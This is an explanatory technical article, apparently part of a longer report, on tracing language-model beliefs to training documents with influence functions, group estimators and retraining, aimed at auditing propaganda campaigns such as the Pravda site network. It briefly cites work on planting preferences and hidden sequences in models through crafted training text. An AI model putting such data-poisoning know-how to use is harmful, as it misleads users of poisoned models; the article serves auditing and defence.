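A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, too many to store or invert, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller. Most methods also compress each gradient, which is a long list of numbers, by multiplying it by a random matrix. This shortens the lists but roughly preserves the dot products between them, so an investigator can store one short list per document and reuse it for every question. Many methods also divide each list by its norm, since long documents would otherwise score highly on almost any question.

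Gradient similarity, the method that needs the least compute, omits the Hessian and so treats the loss as if it curved equally in every direction. It scores a document by the cosine between its compressed gradient and the query's, which requires only one gradient per document and the comparison itself.

TrackStar, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, corrects the gradients before comparing them:

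u(d) = R^(−1/2) P [∇ℓ(d, θ*) / √V], score = cosine of u(d) and u(query)

V holds the typical squared size of the gradient for each weight, which the training software already tracks. Dividing by √V stops a few weights with large gradients from dominating. P is the random matrix that compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. R stands in for the Hessian and records which directions the compressed gradients share. The researchers estimate it partly from the queries themselves, so that wording common to all the test questions counts for less. Fitting R takes one more pass over the training gradients. For 365 million passages, the stored index took 87 terabytes.

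K-FAC stays closest to the real curvature. It replaces the Hessian with a related table, the Fisher information matrix, and assumes the network's layers don't interact. Within each layer, it also assumes the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs, so two small tables can replace one huge one. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries, while K-FAC needs only two tables of a million entries each. A variant called EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct some of the resulting error.

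More of the computation comes afterwards, because the original form of K-FAC needs a full-size gradient for every document, and the software has to recompute these gradients for each new batch of questions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that ranking a whole pretraining corpus for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore used a version of K-FAC that works with compressed gradients.

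### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumed that θ* is a true minimum, where the gradient is zero and the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers stop training large models well before that point, and the loss around the final weights is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse. The usual fix, called damping, adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that, with such fixes, the formula no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect.

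In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interpret an influence score as how strongly the trained model would respond if a document received more weight, not as a prediction of what retraining without the document would produce. An auditor can still use the scores to decide which documents to look at first, but they are weak evidence that the model would have answered differently without a given document.

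Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect might not be very informative. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. The effect of a single document among billions can easily be smaller than that difference. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes earlier work that treats each score as a random quantity for this reason. An auditor would then want the average effect over several training runs, which is prohibitively expensive for a large model. The effect of removing a whole campaign should be easier to distinguish from chance, though single-document scores can miss group effects.

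### Whether influential documents state the claim

Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using EK-FAC on models of up to 50 billion weights. According to Ruis and colleagues' summary, larger models drew on documents more abstractly related to the output than smaller models did. Like most early studies, Grosse's study covered few questions and only a small sample of the training data.

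Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public web dataset of 160 billion tokens, and traced 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college is located. For each fact, they searched the whole dataset and retrieved the ten highest-scoring passages. They then used another language model to judge whether any of the ten stated the fact, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose after one extra training step on a retrieved passage.

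| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Embeddings | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient similarity (corrected by V only) | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Text search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar found passages that influenced the model more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labelled as stating the fact influenced the model less than the sentences TrackStar retrieved did (+0.52% against +0.90%).

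The second measurement favours gradient methods because it takes a training step from the model's final weights, which is also where those methods compute their gradients. If the model learned a fact from a page early in training, another step on that page may change the model little by the end, so the page would score badly despite being the true source. The result is good evidence that stating a fact is different from influencing a model, but not that TrackStar finds the documents from which the model originally learned.

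Many of TrackStar's passages gave the model a basis for guessing the answer. When the model was asked for the native language of a man with a Dutch name, the most influential passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam. When it correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, one of the top passages was about a different man named Alemayehu. Some passages were noise, such as a gaming podcast for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

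The researchers also traced 1,592 wrong answers from the model. Only 28.5% of these had a retrieved passage that supported them, and many of those were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. Most of the others looked like guesses from partial information. So when a model gives a false answer, an auditor can't assume that some page in the corpus states it.

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on two commercial models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked a sample of 5 million documents for 40 factual questions per model. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. They attribute the difference to the larger model's questions being more obscure, such as when a particular library opened. Some of the influential documents gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, which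 an English keyword search would probably have missed.

The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens of a much larger corpus, so it may have left out the documents that mattered most for many questions. This is a serious problem for tracing a campaign, because a sample of this size could miss all of a few hundred articles in a corpus of billions.

### Retraining without the evidence

Neither study established which documents the model had learned its facts from. Sindlinger and colleagues did this by removing the relevant text and training again. They trained GPT-2-type models, which are small by current standards, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that carried the property. They then kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second didn't. The removed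 sentences were probably responsible for those correct answers, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

The facts came from a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model had to choose the right answer from a list averaging about 32 candidates, under three different wordings. The researchers tested facts whose two entities, here Warsaw and Poland, appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. For the facts the full model had learned, they removed every sentence naming both entities. They also removed sentences naming only one of the entities if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions.

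| Training corpus | Facts tested | Full model correct | Model without the evidence correct | Facts known only to the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus (5.6 billion tokens) | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 |
| Wikipedia (4.8 billion tokens) | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 |

The full Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the facts it was tested on, and the second model still got roughly 60% of those right after the removal. It may have guessed from names and common answers, or learned from sentences that the filter missed. It also correctly answered some questions that the full model got wrong, because the removal had made wrong answers less likely. For example, with "Warsaw" removed, the model could choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. The researchers trained each pair of models only once, so some of the 52 and 261 differences may be due to chance.

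Sindlinger and colleagues then scored 5 million sampled sentences, plus the sentences they had removed for the fact in question. They subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. This removes the influence that a sentence has on any answer of the same form. An auditor could compare "the sweetener is harmless" with "the sweetener is harmful" in the same way.

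For facts, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences named both entities with the Common Corpus model, and at most 26% with the Wikipedia model. Sentences picked at random from the 5 million would almost never name both, so the methods detected a real signal. Still, about two-thirds or more of the top-ranked sentences an auditor would see didn't contain the fact. TrackStar did best, followed closely by K-FAC, and gradient similarity did worst.

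The researchers examined K-FAC's top ten results for the Wikipedia facts. Of these sentences, 66% named only one of the two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19% named both. A few contained only the relation, such as "capital of", applied to some other place. About 22% were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these also named a correct entity. The researchers attribute this to the step that divides each gradient by its length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. In the sweetener example, an auditor might get mostly pages that mention the sweetener without discussing its safety.

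Results were better for grammar but varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", only 30% did, whereas BM25 found them every time because it could match the word itself.

The experiment can't show whether the sentences naming one entity were errors or real causes. For the rarer entities, the researchers removed those sentences along with the ones that stated the fact, so the second model's failures could be due to either. Dai and colleagues came closer to an answer for grammar. They ranked the sentences of a Wikipedia corpus by influence on 15 grammatical patterns, excluded every sentence in which their filters found the pattern, and took the top 60,000 remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. Retraining without those 60,000 reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of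 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, for every pattern and in all five models. The median difference was 12 percentage points.

Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 also did less damage. The same was true of removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern, for the five patterns common enough to test, although many more such sentences remained in the corpus. Influence functions can therefore find causes that don't resemble the output. It is less certain that this also holds for claims about the world, because many related sentences support a grammatical pattern, while a claim about one company's product may depend on far fewer.

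### Look-alike documents

For an auditor, the most troublesome false matches are pages on the right subject that don't support the answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test around such pages using FakeWiki, their dataset of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist. For each article they wrote paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which keep the subject, style and much of the wording but delete or alter the facts needed to answer questions about the article. They trained nine open models of 1 to 8 billion weights on this material and asked each model short questions about the articles.

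They compared eleven text-retrieval methods with two of their own. One, SteerFuse, combines text similarity with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal activity as it processes each document. The other is a small network trained on known pairs of answers and sources, with anti-documents as examples to reject. The table gives the percentage of answers for which a correct source was in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

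| How the question was put | Best text retrieval | SteerFuse | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| With many words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Among irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

Every method did badly when the question only hinted at its subject. The trained scorer was the best overall, but it needs thousands of answers whose true sources are already known. The researchers had these because they had invented the facts. An auditor of a commercial model would have to create a similar set of answers, and the scorer might still not work on ordinary web pages. The comparison leaves out influence functions, and Li and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't prove that a document caused the answer.

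Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared influence methods with simpler ones in *DATE-LM*. To test factual tracing, they changed names in the training documents, for example replacing Microsoft with Google, so that the model learned a consistent falsehood and shared words were less help in finding the supporting documents. They measured the share of the supporting documents that each method placed in its top 50.

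| Method | Pythia, 1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 37.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Gradient similarity | 49.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| EK-FAC | 46.5% | 48.5% | too costly to run |

Once the overlap in wording was gone, BM25 lost the lead it had in Chang and colleagues' test. Gradient similarity did clearly better than simple representation similarity in the Pythia model, but the two were nearly tied in the largest model. Representation similarity also takes less compute because it doesn't require gradients.

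No method was best at every task. Jiao and colleagues also tried to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, representation similarity scored 0.989 out of 1 at first, but only 0.585 after the researchers added conversations in which an assistant refused an unsafe request. These resembled the unsafe examples but taught the opposite behaviour. Influence methods had the same problem, while the best purpose-built safety classifiers were hardly affected. Fact-checks make it similarly hard to trace a false claim, because they cover the same subject in similar words but reach the opposite conclusion.

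### Tracing a concept instead of a sentence

The methods so far start from one particular answer, and its incidental wording can distort the results. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech laws. A standard influence function traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

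Their alternative changes what the formula measures. A model processes text in layers, and the activations of a layer are the list of numbers it passes on to the next. Kowal and colleagues choose a direction v in one layer that corresponds to a concept, such as malice. They can find it by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. The strength of the concept in a text x is then

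c(x, θ) = vᵀ a(x, θ)

where a(x, θ) is the list of activations. They replace the gradient of the answer's loss, ∇f, with the gradient of this quantity:

concept influence of d = ∇c(x, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d, θ*)

The score now estimates how much document d contributed to the concept's presence, regardless of which words the model used to express it. For the revenge answer, the top examples were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

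To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion weights on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, for instance because they gave bad medical advice. They then removed the examples with the highest scores and trained again. Removing the examples chosen by concept influence reduced the resulting malice and flattery more than removing those chosen by standard influence functions. Both methods took roughly 20 minutes per 1,000 examples, not counting the time needed to approximate the Hessian.

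A much simpler score, the product of v with the document's activations, took under a minute to compute. It did well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when they didn't, as with a dataset of faulty mathematics that made the model more malicious. Kowal and colleagues traced only broad traits, not factual claims, and tested only fine-tuning data. Speed matters for a pretraining corpus because it is far larger.

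An auditor can cover the many wordings of a question without a concept direction by using the average loss over those wordings as the function f in the original formula. Dai and colleagues used a similar average over several hundred sentence pairs for each grammatical pattern. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so once the software has computed this average gradient, scoring the corpus takes no more computation than it would for a single question.

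## Measuring the influence of a whole group of documents

Testing a campaign's documents one at a time can make all of them look unimportant, as with the manufacturer's 400 blog posts about a sweetener. An investigator therefore needs to measure the group effect, which is the change in the model's answer when a developer retrains it without the entire set. The methods below require a list of suspected documents, and compiling that list is a separate problem.

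### A model that only counts

Suppose a model answers a single question with A or B, and learns from its training data only how often each answer appears. Its loss is lowest when the probability of A equals the share of documents that say A. If 100 campaign documents say A and 10 independent documents say B, that probability is

p = 100 / (100 + 10) = 0.909

Removing one campaign document would lower it by about 0.0008, to 99/109, while removing one of the independent B documents would raise it by about 0.008, to 100/109. Each B document therefore has ten times the effect of a campaign document, and an investigator who looked at the scores one by one could easily dismiss all 100 campaign documents as noise.

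Adding up the scores seems an obvious remedy. With a documents for A and b for B, p = a/(a + b). As the A documents gain weight, p rises at a rate of

b / (a + b)² = 10 / 110² = 0.00083 per document

which is also what the influence function gives for this model. The sum over all 100 campaign documents predicts that removing them would lower p by 0.083, to about 0.83, so the model would still strongly favour A. In fact only the B documents would remain, and p would fall by 0.909, to zero. The true effect is eleven times the prediction.

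Adding up the scores of the campaign's 100 documents underestimates their combined influence, because each score estimates the effect of removing one document while the other 99 stay in place. As more documents are removed, each remaining one has a larger effect.

The ten B documents have the same total score, 0.083, in the opposite direction, although removing them would change p by only 0.091. The two totals have to match because the gradients of all the documents add up to zero where the loss is lowest. Summing the scores therefore makes the two groups look equally important, when one matters ten times as much as the other.

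The size of the error depends on how many other documents on the question the corpus contains. If the corpus has N documents on the question and k of them belong to the campaign, the true effect in this model is N/(N − k) times the summed scores. The table keeps the 100 campaign documents and varies the number of other documents.

| Other documents on the question | p with the campaign | p without it | Fall predicted by the sum | Actual fall |
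|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 say B | 0.909 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| 20 say A, 10 say B | 0.923 | 0.667 | 0.059 | 0.256 |
| 400 say A, 500 say B | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.050 | 0.056 |

In the second row, the belief remains without the campaign because independent documents also support it. In the third row, the campaign is a small part of the discussion, and the sum is nearly right. A real language model also learns from related text, so these exact factors won't apply to it. But the pattern is a problem for tracing propaganda because the sum is least reliable on little-discussed subjects, where a campaign can supply most of the text.

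### The additive formula and its record

For a set of documents S, the standard group estimate extends the single-document formula by adding up the gradients:

f(without S) − f(with S) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ (over d in S) ∇ℓ(d, θ*)

The same inverse Hessian multiplies every gradient, so the group's score is exactly the sum of its members' scores. An investigator who has already scored each document can score any group by addition.

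Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, ran the first large test of this formula. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, on five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 examples. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. They made most groups from similar examples, such as ones with similar features or gradients, because they expected the formula to be least accurate for such groups. They then retrained the classifier once for each group, leaving that group out.

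The estimates were often far too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order. Their rank correlation with the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means the order is perfect. In another test, on sentences written by paid workers, the number of sentences a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence, so volume alone is a poor guide to which organiser mattered most.

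Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why the ordering held up so well, and they constructed artificial cases in which it broke down. One of their results covers identical copies directly. They compared the additive estimate with a more accurate one, the Newton approximation, which recalculates the Hessian without the removed group. For k copies of one example, the two differ by a factor of

1 / (1 − k h)

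where h is the share that one copy contributes to the curvature of the loss in its own direction. If the counting model learns p by squared error, as the average of 100 ones and 10 zeros, then h is 1/110 and the factor is 1/(1 − 100/110), or 11. The factor is large when few other examples constrain the model in the same direction. It also varies from group to group, so a campaign on a neglected subject can rank below a less important group on a popular one.

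### Why some papers report underestimates and others double counting

In the other direction, the counting example starts with only the ten B documents, so p is zero, and adds 100 A documents. The first bit of weight on an A document raises p at a rate of 1/10 per document. Extrapolating to 100 documents predicts a rise of 10, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The actual rise is 0.909, so the sum is now eleven times too large.

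The real difference between the two corpora is 0.909 in both cases, and only the starting point of the extrapolation has changed. As the number of A documents grows, p rises steeply at first and then flattens. Extrapolating from the flat part, after the model has learned from all the copies, therefore underestimates the effect of removing the group. Extrapolating from the steep part, before the model has learned from any of them, overestimates the effect of adding the group.

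This resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature. Koh and colleagues found that the formula underestimates the effect of removing a group, and noted that it tends to overestimate the effect of adding one. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors. Its introduction says that additive scores double-count the overlap between near-duplicates, which is the error for adding documents. A later passage says that additive scores underestimate the effect of retraining without similar examples, which is the error for removing them. Tracing a belief in a finished model means estimating the effect of removing documents, so an investigator should expect the sum to be too low.

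The same overlap causes trouble for people choosing which documents to add to training data. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* found that picking pretraining data one item at a time gave different selections, and worse models, than a brute-force search for the best group. In *When do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?*, Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that selecting data by two common scores, the leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value, can fall arbitrarily far short of the best selection, partly because of duplicates. The Shapley value averages what a document adds over every order in which the documents could be added.

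Suppose a model needs to process a claim only once to learn it, and the corpus has 100 copies. Each copy then has a leave-one-out effect of zero. The Shapley value gives each copy a hundredth of the credit. These shares add up to the group's total effect, but each copy still looks negligible, and computing exact Shapley values requires retraining the model on an enormous number of subsets.

### Adding a term for pairs of documents

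Heo and colleagues correct the sum with a term that measures how documents overlap. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(dᵢ, θ*), so that removing document i shifts the weights by roughly uᵢ/n. Removing the set S then shifts them by

δ = (1/n) Σ (over i in S) uᵢ

The additive formula multiplies δ by the gradient of f, which amounts to treating f as a straight line. Heo and colleagues keep the next term of the expansion, which accounts for the curve in f:

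f(θ* + δ) − f(θ*) ≈ ∇f(θ*)ᵀ δ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ

Here H_f is the Hessian of f, the loss on the answer being traced, and not of the loss on the whole corpus. Substituting δ gives

effect of removing S ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(θ*)ᵀ uᵢ + (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(i, j), where κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ

The first sum is the old additive score, and the second runs over every pair of documents in the group. Where f curves upwards, κ is positive if two documents move the weights in similar directions, negative if they move them in opposite directions, and close to zero if their effects are unrelated. A group of m near-copies has m² pairs, each with positive κ, so the second sum grows with m², while the additive score grows in proportion to m.

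Adding S instead of removing it changes the sign of the first sum but not the second. The correction therefore increases the estimated loss from removing supporting documents and decreases the estimated gain from adding them. Both changes are in the right direction to correct the errors in the counting example.

To test the formula, Heo and colleagues retrained small models without groups of similar examples, usually 400 at a time. They tested 50 groups for each of six combinations of dataset and model. The models were a logistic regression, networks with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and ResNet-9, a small image classifier, so none was a language model. The additive score's rank correlation with the retraining results ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero on harder datasets. The corrected score raised the correlation in all six settings, by as much as 0.67. A correction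 from 2020, which refines the estimated shift in the weights but does not account for the curve in f, was unstable.

The counting model shows how much the pairwise term can leave out. Its one weight is the log-odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)), and f is the loss on answer A. We remove 90 of the 100 campaign documents, because removing all 100 would make the true loss infinite.

| Estimate of the rise in the loss on A | Value |
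|---|---|
| Additive score | 0.082 |
| With the pairwise term | 0.115 |
| Retraining | 0.598 |

The correction has the right sign but closes only about 6% of the gap. Most of the remaining error comes from δ, the shift in log-odds, which the method still estimates by addition as 0.9, while retraining gives 2.3. With δ at 0.9, even an exact account of f would give only 0.125. The groups in Heo and colleagues' tests were mostly small parts of their datasets, so the method may do much worse on a campaign that supplies most of the documents on its subject.

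Heo and colleagues applied the method to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, but to choose training data, not to predict the effect of removing it. They selected 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000, fine-tuned the model on them, and measured its performance on seven tasks. The average score was 66.9 with the pairwise term, 63.0 with a random selection and 57.3 with additive scores. The additive scores did worse than random selection, which is good evidence that they kept picking near-copies. The results are weaker evidence about whether scores corrected with the pairwise term would predict if a belief survives, because the experiment never compared predicted and actual effects for any group.

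### Contributions that cancel inside a sum

A total near zero can mean that no document in the group had much effect, or that some strongly supported the answer while others strongly opposed it. In the counting example, the scores of all 110 documents sum to exactly zero, yet the model would have no opinion without them. A campaign's scores could partly cancel in the same way if some of its pages say a sweetener is harmless while others repeat the claim that it is harmful in order to rebut it.

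*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting a group's documents into clusters by how each document would shift the model's weights, then calculating each cluster's contribution separately. These contributions still add up to the group's original score. In one group of handwritten digits, two clusters had opposite effects on the model's loss for several of the ten digits. Across 100 such groups, the effects of the two clusters were usually almost unrelated, with a median cosine similarity of −0.03.

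Their improved estimate multiplies each cluster's contribution by its own coefficient. To choose the coefficients, they add a term to the objective that accounts for the curvature lost when the group is removed, much as the Newton approximation does. With a single cluster, the method can only rescale the whole group's score. That would be enough for the counting model fitted by squared error, because the best coefficient is exactly 11. The correction would be less exact for a language model, because its loss isn't quadratic.

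Choi and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which is 1 when the predicted changes match the reference in size as well as order. Using two clusters instead of one raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression on images of dogs and fish, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for ResNet-9. For a small network trained on digits, it was already 0.993 with one cluster.

These tests compared the influence estimates with a computed response instead of the result of full retraining. To compute it, the researchers started from the trained model and searched for new weights that discount the group's documents, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on the training data or moving its weights far. Earlier work had shown that influence estimates for neural networks match this response better than they match retraining, so the scores are high partly because the response is easier to estimate.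 The tests also used random groups of training documents, which are much less alike than the documents in a campaign.

Choi and colleagues also found that a group's additive score tends to be less accurate when its members' individual scores vary more. An investigator could treat a large spread as a warning sign, but a small spread doesn't show that the additive score is accurate. In the counting example, all 100 campaign documents have the same score, so the spread is zero, but the additive score is wrong by a factor of eleven.

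### Scoring whole domains of a pretraining corpus

So far, group scores have been most useful to developers deciding how much of each kind of text to train on. *TiKMiX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large web corpus into 26 subject domains and scored each domain as one group. It added up the gradients of a domain's documents and multiplied the total by the inverse Hessian once, rather than repeating this step, which takes the most computation, for every document. About 100 million tokens were enough for a measurement. The same shortcut would let an investigator score a suspected campaign of any size against a question with little more computation than the gradients require.

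The paper's formula multiplies the sum of the documents' gradients by one fixed matrix, which gives the same number as summing their individual scores. This saves computation but doesn't correct for duplicates, even though the paper argues that summing scores is insufficient because it misses interactions between documents.

Wang and colleagues tested the scores by training a model with 1 billion weights on 500 billion tokens for each of ten mixtures of the domains. A mixture's total influence correlated with the model's average score on standard benchmarks (r = 0.789), though with only ten mixtures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95. Using the influence scores to adjust the mixture during training gave an average benchmark result of 45.5, compared with 43.9 for the strongest rival method.

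This is far closer to commercial pretraining than the tests on image classifiers. But the researchers changed the proportions of broad subjects and measured general ability. A campaign is usually a tiny part of one domain, and it could have a large effect on a model's belief about a single claim without visibly changing benchmark results.

### Exact derivatives don't solve the problem

Part of the error in influence scores comes from approximating the Hessian and from assuming that training reached a minimum. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes both sources of error. Training is a series of small calculations, so the method can work backwards through the whole run and add up how a slight change in each document's weight would have altered the final answer. This gives the exact derivative of the answer with respect to every document's weight. The method requires a training procedure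 in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so developers may have to modify an ordinary procedure to use it.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by deleting random parts of the training data and retraining. When they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97. Existing methods did no better than guessing. For ResNet-9, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for existing methods. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the method extrapolates along a straight line.

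The derivative in the counting example was exact too, but its estimate of the group effect was off by a factor of eleven. Tests that delete documents at random also fail to reveal this kind of error. A random tenth of that corpus would contain, on average, ten A documents and one B document. Removing them leaves 90 A documents and 9 B documents, so p stays at 0.909. Accurate predictions for random subsets are therefore weak evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing a whole campaign.

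MAGIC also takes three to five times as much compute to trace each answer as it takes to train the model. It gives the investigator a score for every document, which is worthwhile when there are no suspects yet. If the investigator suspects a single campaign, retraining the model without that campaign's documents takes less compute, and the retrained model can then answer any number of questions.

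### Retraining without the group

Retraining directly tests whether a model would still hold a belief without a campaign. The investigator removes all of the campaign's documents from the corpus, trains the model again, and asks both models the same set of reworded questions. This takes one extra training run for the whole campaign, however many documents it contains.

The two runs should differ only in their data. Dai and colleagues, who used this design in their grammar experiments, started each new model from the same initial weights as the original. They kept the remaining sentences in the same order and compared the two models after the same number of passes through the data. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that fixing these choices lets researchers study one particular model instead of an average over many training runs. Dai and colleagues also did a run with an equal amount of unrelated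 text removed, which shows how much of the change comes from having less data.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses retraining to compare attribution methods. For each text being traced, the researchers removed the training samples that scored highest under each method and trained a new model from scratch. Removing the samples chosen by the paper's own method lowered the text's probability more than removing those chosen by BM25 or TrackStar. The paper calls such retraining intractable in most practical settings. For a large commercial model, each retraining would repeat months of training, and a developer checking ten suspected campaigns separately would have to do it ten times.

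Some substitutes take less compute, but each measures something different. A developer could retrain a smaller model on the reduced corpus. But Graf and colleagues found that the share of a planted preference that survived instruction tuning varied with model size, so the small model might keep a belief that the large one would lose, or lose one that the large one would keep. A developer could also train the existing model further on the campaign's documents, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media, but that doesn't show what the documents contributed as part of the full corpus.

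A third option is to learn group effects from examples. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes AirRep, a network trained on many subsets of data, each labelled with its measured effect on a model's predictions. AirRep combines the documents in a group using learned weights instead of a plain sum, so it can in principle learn to discount copies. In tests on instruction-tuned models, it matched the best gradient methods and was nearly a hundred times faster to use. However, training it requires first measuring the effect of every subset, and a network trained on ordinary subsets may not be accurate for a campaign.

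Group estimators are poorly tested at scale because retraining large models is expensive. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) observes that researchers have largely developed attribution methods separately from ways to evaluate them. Sindlinger and colleagues add that researchers who previously evaluated influence functions on language-model pretraining assumed that the functions worked. The retraining tests of group estimators described above either used small models or deleted random examples from fine-tuning data. No published study appears to have removed a coherent set of documents from a large model's pretraining corpus, retrained the model, and compared the result with a group estimator's prediction.

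## Deciding whether influential documents belong to one campaign

To test a campaign's group effect, an investigator needs a list of its documents. An investigator who starts from a suspicious answer has only a ranking of documents by their similarity to the answer or their influence on it. The ranking doesn't show who was behind the documents, and most of the evidence about that is outside the training data.

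### From a ranking to a finding

Deciding whether the ranked documents were coordinated takes five stages. Researchers have worked on each stage separately, but nobody appears to have run the whole sequence on a language model.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect candidates | The claim in several wordings, and the corpus | Documents that state the claim or influence the answer | Tests on language models, with many misses |
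| 2. Group near-copies | The candidate documents | Groups of matching texts, with the web address and date of every copy | Tests on web text, mainly for removing duplicates |
| 3. Cluster the groups | One text and one gradient per group | Clusters with similar wording or similar effects on the model | Tests of gradient clustering mainly on image and malware classifiers |
| 4. Look for common control | The addresses and dates in each cluster | A judgement about who ran the sites | Investigations of campaigns by hand, without reference to a model |
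| 5. Test the group's effect | The documents under common control | The change in the answer without them | Tests on small models and fine-tuning data |

The first stage should pool the results of text search, embeddings and influence scores, because each finds documents that the others miss. The pooled list can still omit documents that caused the belief, such as the texts that Bouaziz and colleagues built to teach a model a sequence that appeared in none of them.

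The investigator needs to read only one of 400 identical posts in the second stage but has to remove all 400 in the final test. The copies' addresses matter as much as their number because the fourth stage depends on those addresses. If the developer deleted duplicates before training, the investigator has to get the other addresses from the raw crawl.

The last stage uses retraining or, at less cost and with less reliability, a group estimator.

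### Similar gradients don't identify an author

A document's gradient depends only on its tokens and the model's weights. Two identical articles therefore have the same gradient, whether one person posted both or two strangers did.

Suppose the corpus contains a post calling a sweetener harmless, paid for by the sweetener's manufacturer, a university study that reaches the same conclusion, and another of the manufacturer's posts, about its new factory. Clustering by gradient would tend to group the first post with the study, because training on either one makes "harmless" more probable after the sweetener's name. The manufacturer controls both posts, but their gradients may be almost unrelated.

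Gradient clustering is still useful because it can group paraphrases that share few words and separate a claim from a rebuttal that repeats its wording. An organiser's favourite phrases also affect the gradient, but comparing the texts directly would find those phrases with much less computation.

Similar opinions don't prove common control either. For DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026), researchers chose ten pro-Russian outlets. They mapped the outlets' owners and political affiliations before reading a month of their political coverage, which was uniformly pro-Russian. The coverage alone could not have ruled out that the editors simply agreed with one another.

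### How investigators connected the Pravda sites

VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) argues for a common operator by tracing links from a single Pravda site aimed at France. Four sister sites had the same server address in Russia, the same page code and the same outgoing links. Four of the five sites also had the same registration date. An unusual string, "ZOV", in the source code of similar pages led to 41 sites for towns in and around Ukraine, which used the same browser icon as the first five. The server addresses led to another 147 older portals, for a total of 193.

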